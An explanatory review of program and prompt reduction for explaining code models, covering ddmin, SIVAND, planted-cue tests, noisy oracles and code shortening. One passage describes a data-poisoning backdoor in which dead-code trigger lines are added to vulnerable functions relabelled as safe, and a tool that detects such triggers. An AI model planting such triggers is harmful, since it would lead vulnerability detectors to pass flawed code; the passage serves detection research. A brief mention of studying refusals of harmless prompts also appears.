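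The planted cue was either a single token, two tokens that determined the label only when both were present, or two tokens whose order determined the label. The table shows the share of cue tokens that three attribution methods ranked at the top for film reviews. BERT is a Transformer for ordinary text. LIME is the closest of the three methods to a reducer because it removes random sets of tokens and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the prediction.

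| Method | Model | One token | Both tokens | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | Recurrent | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Size of the gradient | BERT | 99% | 87% | 96% |
| Gradient times input | Recurrent | 100% | 35% | 81% |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 59% | 35% | 50% |
| LIME | Recurrent | 100% | 66% | 80% |
| LIME | BERT | 99% | 77% | 71% |

A method that finds a single-token cue almost every time can miss much of a two-token cue, and the best method for one model may do badly on another. A planted-cue test of reducers should therefore include multi-token cues and more than one kind of model. Bastings and colleagues also found that LIME did worse on average when it erased tokens than when it replaced them with a marker. Reducers such as SIVAND also erase tokens, but we can't infer from LIME's results how well they would do.

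No one seems to have published such a test of ddmin, Perses or a similar reducer on a code model. Hussain and colleagues came closest. They added lines of dead code, such as `int capacity = 5333;`, to vulnerable functions in the training data and relabelled those functions as safe, so that a model would learn to treat any function with one of these triggers as safe. They did the same for clone detection, where a model predicts whether two pieces of code do the same thing.

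The tool OSeqL removes one line at a time and records the model's output. Among the lines whose removal changes the prediction, it looks for one with an unusually large effect on the score. It identified the planted line in an average of 98% of cases across five models pretrained on code or text.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the test included only functions in which adding the trigger had changed the prediction. Removing the trigger line restores the original function and therefore the original prediction. OSeqL could fail only if the effect of removing that line didn't stand out or removing another line had a larger effect.

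OSeqL reported a trigger in 55% of the trigger-free vulnerability samples and 75% of the trigger-free clone samples. Hussain and colleagues rightly count these as false alarms, since they want to find triggers. Some of the reported lines may still correctly explain the model's prediction, because removing them changed it. But 39% of the false alarms in vulnerability detection were a single curly brace, which suggests that the model was often reacting to broken syntax.

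A reducer could fail this test even if the trigger fully determined the prediction. If the model classifies most small fragments as safe, a reducer that only has to preserve "safe" can delete the trigger along with the code that made the function look vulnerable. To test a reducer fairly, researchers should plant a trigger for a label that the model doesn't give to nearly empty code. They should also choose programs in which the other code supports a different label, or the reducer may keep that code instead of the trigger.

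The reverse test adds something irrelevant to the input and checks whether it receives a low score. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes this test for FeatureSHAP, an attribution method for language models that work with code, using random or realistic-looking noise. The test assumes that the model ignores the noise. Adding an empty function often changed the predictions of Risse and Böhme's detectors, so a high score for irrelevant code might be correct.

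### Do reduced programs help people?

There doesn't seem to be a published user study of reduced programs either. Rabin and colleagues planned one to find out whether ordinary programmers could use SIVAND, and acknowledge that they need such a study to confirm that the tool's output gives enough insight into a model.

The closest evidence is the small Facebook study in *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, which covered 30 randomly chosen predictions. Its favourable ratings don't apply to SIVAND, because the participants saw small edits to readable code, whereas a line like `d f(Sg[]r){em.s(C.D,"");Main(r);}` takes some effort to read even for someone who knows how it was produced.

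A better study would ask people to predict how the model will respond to changes in the full program, instead of collecting ratings, and would compare people who have seen the reduced program with people who haven't. Reduced programs could easily mislead people, since renaming key variables in the full programs usually left the model's prediction unchanged.

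## Does the method work on pre-trained and large language models of code?

Wang and colleagues applied reduction to CodeBERT, so the method can be used on pre-trained models. There doesn't seem to be a published replication of the 2020 and 2021 experiments with SIVAND and P2IM on a current large language model, so it's unknown how much of a Java method such a model needs as input to name it, or how often it would still report a vulnerability after a reducer had deleted the bug. The available evidence comes from prompt reduction and from studies that shorten code to save money.

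### When are two outputs the same?

Code2vec predicts one name from a fixed vocabulary, so its oracle can compare names. A large language model may write a paragraph or a whole function, so its oracle needs a rule for which differences matter. For example, a model might describe a method as "Returns the sum of two numbers" and, after a deletion, as "Adds two numbers and returns the result". An oracle that compares the text would reject the deletion even though the meaning is the same, so the reducer would keep code that doesn't affect the meaning of the description.

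If the output is code, the oracle can run tests on it and accept any version that passes, even if the wording differs. But after a deletion, the model may solve the task with a different algorithm. The reduced input then shows what the model needs to find *some* solution, not what led to its original one.

A third option is to keep the original output $y$ and check whether the model still considers it likely. If $p$ is the original input and $q$ the smaller candidate, the oracle accepts $q$ when

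$$\log P(y \mid q) \geq \log P(y \mid p) - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest acceptable drop. This needs no sampling, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. It can also make the deleted code look less important than it was. When the model scores the tenth token of $y$, it has the first nine in front of it, and these may contain the very information that the reducer deleted from the input.

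Some behaviours, such as refusal, allow a simpler test. *DDOR* (2026) applies delta debugging to harmless prompts that a language model refuses to answer, to find the smallest part that triggers the refusal.

### How noise misleads ddmin

Language models usually sample each output token from the probabilities they compute. The temperature setting controls how random this sampling is, and at temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token. With any randomness, the same input can pass the oracle once and fail the next time, but the proof that ddmin's result is 1-minimal assumes that an input always gets the same result.

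When the oracle wrongly accepts a candidate, ddmin continues from the smaller program and never restores the deleted code. This does more damage than a wrong rejection, which may leave some unnecessary code in the result.

Suppose ddmin tries 30 candidates that have lost something important, and the model still produces the original output for each of them 20% of the time. If the oracle runs each candidate $k$ times and accepts it only when every run matches, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is

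$$1 - (1 - 0.2^k)^{30}.$$

This is 99.9% for a single run, 71% for two runs and 1% for five. But a stricter oracle also rejects good candidates more often. A candidate that reproduces the output 95% of the time has only a 77% chance of passing five runs in a row.

Software testers have the same problem with tests that fail only sometimes. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) combines statistical checks with rollback, which lets the reducer undo a deletion. In experiments with a mobile robot and a lift dispatch system, the reduced inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. If this also happens with language models, a reduced prompt could make an output look more certain than it was with the full prompt.

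Repeated runs also cost money. In *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification*, Hrubec and Cito (2026) paid about $0.19 per attempt to have GPT-4.1 fix a bug, with prompts of about 87,000 language-model tokens. At that price, testing 350 candidates, about as many as SIVAND tries for a short Java method, would cost $65, or $327 with five runs of each. A prompt that long would probably need many more candidates, but a prompt with one short method is hundreds of times smaller, so cost is hardly an obstacle to repeating the method-naming experiments.

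### Reducing a worked example with ddmin

The closest successor to SIVAND for large language models reduces part of a prompt instead of a program. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and SIVAND co-author Alipour (2026) studied a prompt that asks a model to turn English requests for Python functions into logical formulas. The prompt includes a 1,749-character worked example that breaks two requests into numbered conditions, such as "takes a list of numbers as input", and combines the conditions into formulas.

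ddmin deleted characters from the example. After each deletion, the model had to formalise two new pairs of requests. The oracle accepted the shorter example only if the formulas matched those that the model had produced with the full example, and did so again in a second run. The researchers used six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each at temperatures 0 and 0.5.

ddmin removed 65.3% of the characters on average, with a range from 38.4% to 87.3%. Alfageeh and colleagues say that this "fully" preserved the models' output, but their own follow-up contradicts them. When they ran each model ten more times with its reduced example, only four of the six matched the original conditions every time at temperature 0, and only three did at 0.5. Two matching runs were evidently not enough to rule out unstable candidates. Even at temperature 0, one of the ten runs of Mistral-Small-24B differed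 from the rest.

They also conclude that the models need the example's "logical skeleton" but not the prose. The difference in deletion rates is smaller than this suggests: ddmin deleted 54% of the characters in labels such as `C1`, which belong to the skeleton, and 73% of those in the notes on how one request relates to the next. These rates varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 17 and 26 percentage points.

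Larger models generally tolerated more deletion, and size accounted for 54% of the variation between runs. Alfageeh and colleagues report that model "family" accounted for 91% and infer that architecture and training also matter. But their family variable has a separate value for each of the six models, so the 91% mainly shows that two runs of the same model give similar results.

In the most useful experiment, each model received the examples that ddmin had reduced for the other five. A fragment that works only for the model it was reduced for may depend on that model's peculiarities. Of the 30 combinations, 22 produced usable output at temperature 0, with an average accuracy of 78.1%, so most of the fragments contained information that other models could use.

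The example reduced for Qwen-2.5-32b worked for none of the other models. Changing the sampling temperature to 0.5 led ddmin to keep about 97 language-model tokens for the same model instead of 63, and this longer version worked for all five models, with an average accuracy of 93.4%.

All of this concerns a single worked example, which mainly shows the model what form its answer should take. In the method-naming experiments, by contrast, the model had to name the reduced program itself. The study therefore provides little evidence about which parts of a program a language model relies on.

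Two other recent papers use language models to do the reducing, though neither tries to explain a code model's prediction. *SimP* (2026) takes a program that triggers a compiler bug and asks a language model for six shortened versions at a time. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) has a model write a reducer for failing test inputs, then gives the shortened inputs to a model that repairs the program.

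### Shortening code to save computation

"Program simplification" can also mean shortening every program in a dataset to reduce the compute needed to train and run a model. The goal is to preserve average accuracy rather than any particular prediction. Researchers usually train the model on the shortened programs too, so, as with ROAR, its accuracy may provide little information about a model trained on full programs.

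DietCode is an early example. In *Diet Code Is Healthy*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) began by measuring the average attention CodeBERT gives to each token and to 21 kinds of statement across a large collection of functions. Among Java statements, method signatures received the most attention and `case` statements the least, a little over half as much.

DietCode then selects the statements with the most total attention that fit within a given length. This limit is slightly above the target length, so DietCode next deletes low-attention tokens until the program is short enough. In one example, it cuts a method that reads a file from 118 tokens to 77 and then to 60.

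Zhang and colleagues compared this with keeping random tokens and keeping the most common ones. The table shows CodeBERT's results after training on each kind of input. In code search, the model must find the function that matches a description, and the score is the average of one divided by the correct function's rank. The summary score, BLEU, measures how much a generated summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary.

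| Input | Search, Java | Search, Python | Summaries, Java | Summaries, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full code | 0.74 | 0.84 | 18.95 | 19.04 |
| 60%, by attention | 0.71 | 0.81 | 17.29 | 17.08 |
| 60%, random | 0.68 | 0.80 | 15.63 | 16.04 |
| 60%, most common tokens | 0.66 | 0.78 | 16.13 | 16.55 |

DietCode cut training time for Java code search from 21 hours to 11. But random deletion did nearly as well as DietCode's selection in code search, especially in Python, so code must be redundant enough that a retrained model can work with many different selections of tokens. A small drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that DietCode's selection contains the code that CodeBERT relied on.

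Zhang and colleagues also claim that SIVAND would need "hundreds of hours" for 10,000 functions, while DietCode needs less than two minutes. They timed SIVAND on 50 functions, which took 104 minutes for Java and 77 minutes for Python. At that rate, 10,000 functions would take about 347 hours for Java and 257 for Python, so the claim follows from their sample. It also fits the times that Rabin and colleagues measured for method naming, which come to 294 hours for code2vec and 164 for code2seq.

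But the Transformer that looked for misused variables, which like CodeBERT needs no parsing, took only 3 seconds per function, or a little over 8 hours for 10,000. CodeBERT may take longer per query than that smaller Transformer, but the estimate for CodeBERT is probably still too high.

DietCode is fast because it looks up precomputed averages instead of querying the model about each program. For the same reason, it can't show what a particular prediction depends on.

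*Structural-semantics Guided Program Simplification for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to syntax trees. Its tool, SSGPS, removes nodes of types that receive little attention. On three models that summarise code, it cut training and testing time by 20 to 40% and lowered performance by less than 4%.

Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that SSGPS keeps the structure the models rely on, but the small loss could come from redundancy here too. Their measure of importance also favours common node types. It adds up the attention received by all nodes of one type in a program, so a type with many nodes can score high even if each receives little.

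SlimCode, the tool in *Natural Is The Best* (2024), deletes tokens based on their nature rather than on the model's attention. It scored 9.46% higher than DietCode on code search and 5.15% higher on summaries, and was 133 times faster. It also lowered the cost of a GPT-4 query by up to 24%, with comparable results.

If a rule that ignores the model preserves accuracy better than the model's attention weights do, those weights are a poor guide to which code the model needs. This conclusion applies only to DietCode's weights, which are averaged over many programs and taken from CodeBERT before it learned either task. *LEANCODE* (2025) argues for using knowledge of the model again, in place of SlimCode's fixed priorities. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2026) instead removes token sequences common to many programs.

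### Shortened code and large language models

Most formatting has no effect on what a program does, so it is an obvious thing to remove. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed optional spaces, indentation and line breaks from programs with a missing middle section and asked ten language models to fill it in. This reduced the number of input tokens by 24.5% on average, and the share of solutions that passed the tests hardly changed. For DeepSeek-V3, it rose from 79.1% to 80.0%.

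Gemini 1.5 did significantly worse when Pan and colleagues removed only one kind of formatting, but apparently not when they removed all of it. A reducer that tried to remove one kind at a time might therefore keep all the formatting. The result also shows that a model can respond to formatting even if it does well without any.

Hrubec and Cito went further and minified the code, removing comments, documentation, import statements and optional spacing, and shortening names. They tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues in Python projects. A language model first ranked the project's files by relevance. It then received the most relevant ones in a single prompt, up to 100,000 tokens, and had to write a fix that passed the project's tests.

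With GPT-5-mini, minification cut the average input by about 42%, from 90,535 tokens to 52,776. The share of issues solved fell from 50% to 38%, a large drop that eliminated about a quarter of the successes. Hrubec and Cito say the effect is largely independent of difficulty, and the drop is between 10 and 17 points for all but the hardest issues, none of which the model solved with or without minification. But in relative terms, the loss was greater for issues that take an engineer one to four hours. The rate for these fell from 19% to 7%, a loss of almost two thirds of the successes.

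They also tested most changes separately, using GPT-4.1 on 100 issues:

| Change | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| Remove comments | 45 |
| Remove documentation strings | 43 |
| Remove blank lines | 41 |
| Remove imports | 39 |
| Reduce indentation | 36 |
| Shorten variable names | 38 |
| Shorten variable names, with a list of the originals | 43 |
| Shorten function names | 42 |
| Shorten function names, with a list of the originals | 47 |

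The model solved five fewer issues when blank lines were removed, although blank lines contain no information about the bug. This suggests that differences of about five are mostly noise. The standard error of each rate is about five points, and Hrubec and Cito warn against reading much into small differences. The drop was slightly larger when variable names were shortened. This may be because the model relies on names, as the older models did, or because an issue report that mentions a variable by name no longer matches the code.

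Reducing the indentation had the largest effect, largely because of formatting errors in the model's fixes. The prompt specified the usual four spaces for the fix, but the model sometimes didn't use them, which made the resulting code invalid. A test-based oracle would count this as a loss of necessary evidence, even though the model may have understood the bug as well as before.

The averages also combine losses and gains. A fall from 50 to 38 solved issues could mean that the model lost 12 and gained none, or that it lost 25 and gained 13. In the second case, about twice as many of the original fixes would have depended on the deleted text or on chance. Separating those two causes requires repeated runs on each issue. Similarly, an unchanged average shows that a model can do about as well without the deleted code, but its individual answers may still have changed.

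The results may not apply to other systems. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1 are no longer among the strongest models, and they couldn't run the code in this set-up. An agent that can run tests might notice an indentation error and correct it.

*Token Sugar* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces 799 common patterns in Python programs with shorthand that a converter can turn back into the exact original code. For example, a loop that appends values to a list becomes one new token plus the names that vary. The shorthand reduced the number of tokens by up to 15.1%.

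Sun and colleagues then trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on code in this shorthand. On 164 programming problems, one model solved as many as a version trained on ordinary code, and the other two each solved one fewer (0.6 percentage points). The best of the three solved only about a quarter of the problems, so the test is weak evidence about stronger models. It also doesn't show which code a model can do without, because the shorthand still contains everything in the original.

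### Can a model predict the effect of a deletion?

If a model could predict how its own answer would change after a deletion, a single query might replace many. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions instead of code. They added a hint such as "Hint: A" to each question and recorded whether removing it changed the model's answer. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change, and to what.

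After this training, Qwen3-8B got both parts right in 83.4% of cases, up from 8.9%. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, reached only 58.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that models have "privileged access" to their own workings, which helps them explain themselves.

A simpler explanation for this task is that the trained copy of Qwen could ignore the hint and answer the question, since only the question remains once the hint is removed. Llama would often choose a different answer. The advantage may therefore show only that the copy answers questions like the original Qwen, not that it can tell how the hint influenced Qwen.

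The experiment avoids one weakness of reduced programs, because a question without a hint is a normal input. But it always removes the same kind of text from the same place, whereas there are a huge number of possible deletions in a program. The training data also has to come from real deletions. Li and colleagues say users should still check such explanations against direct experiments when the stakes are high.
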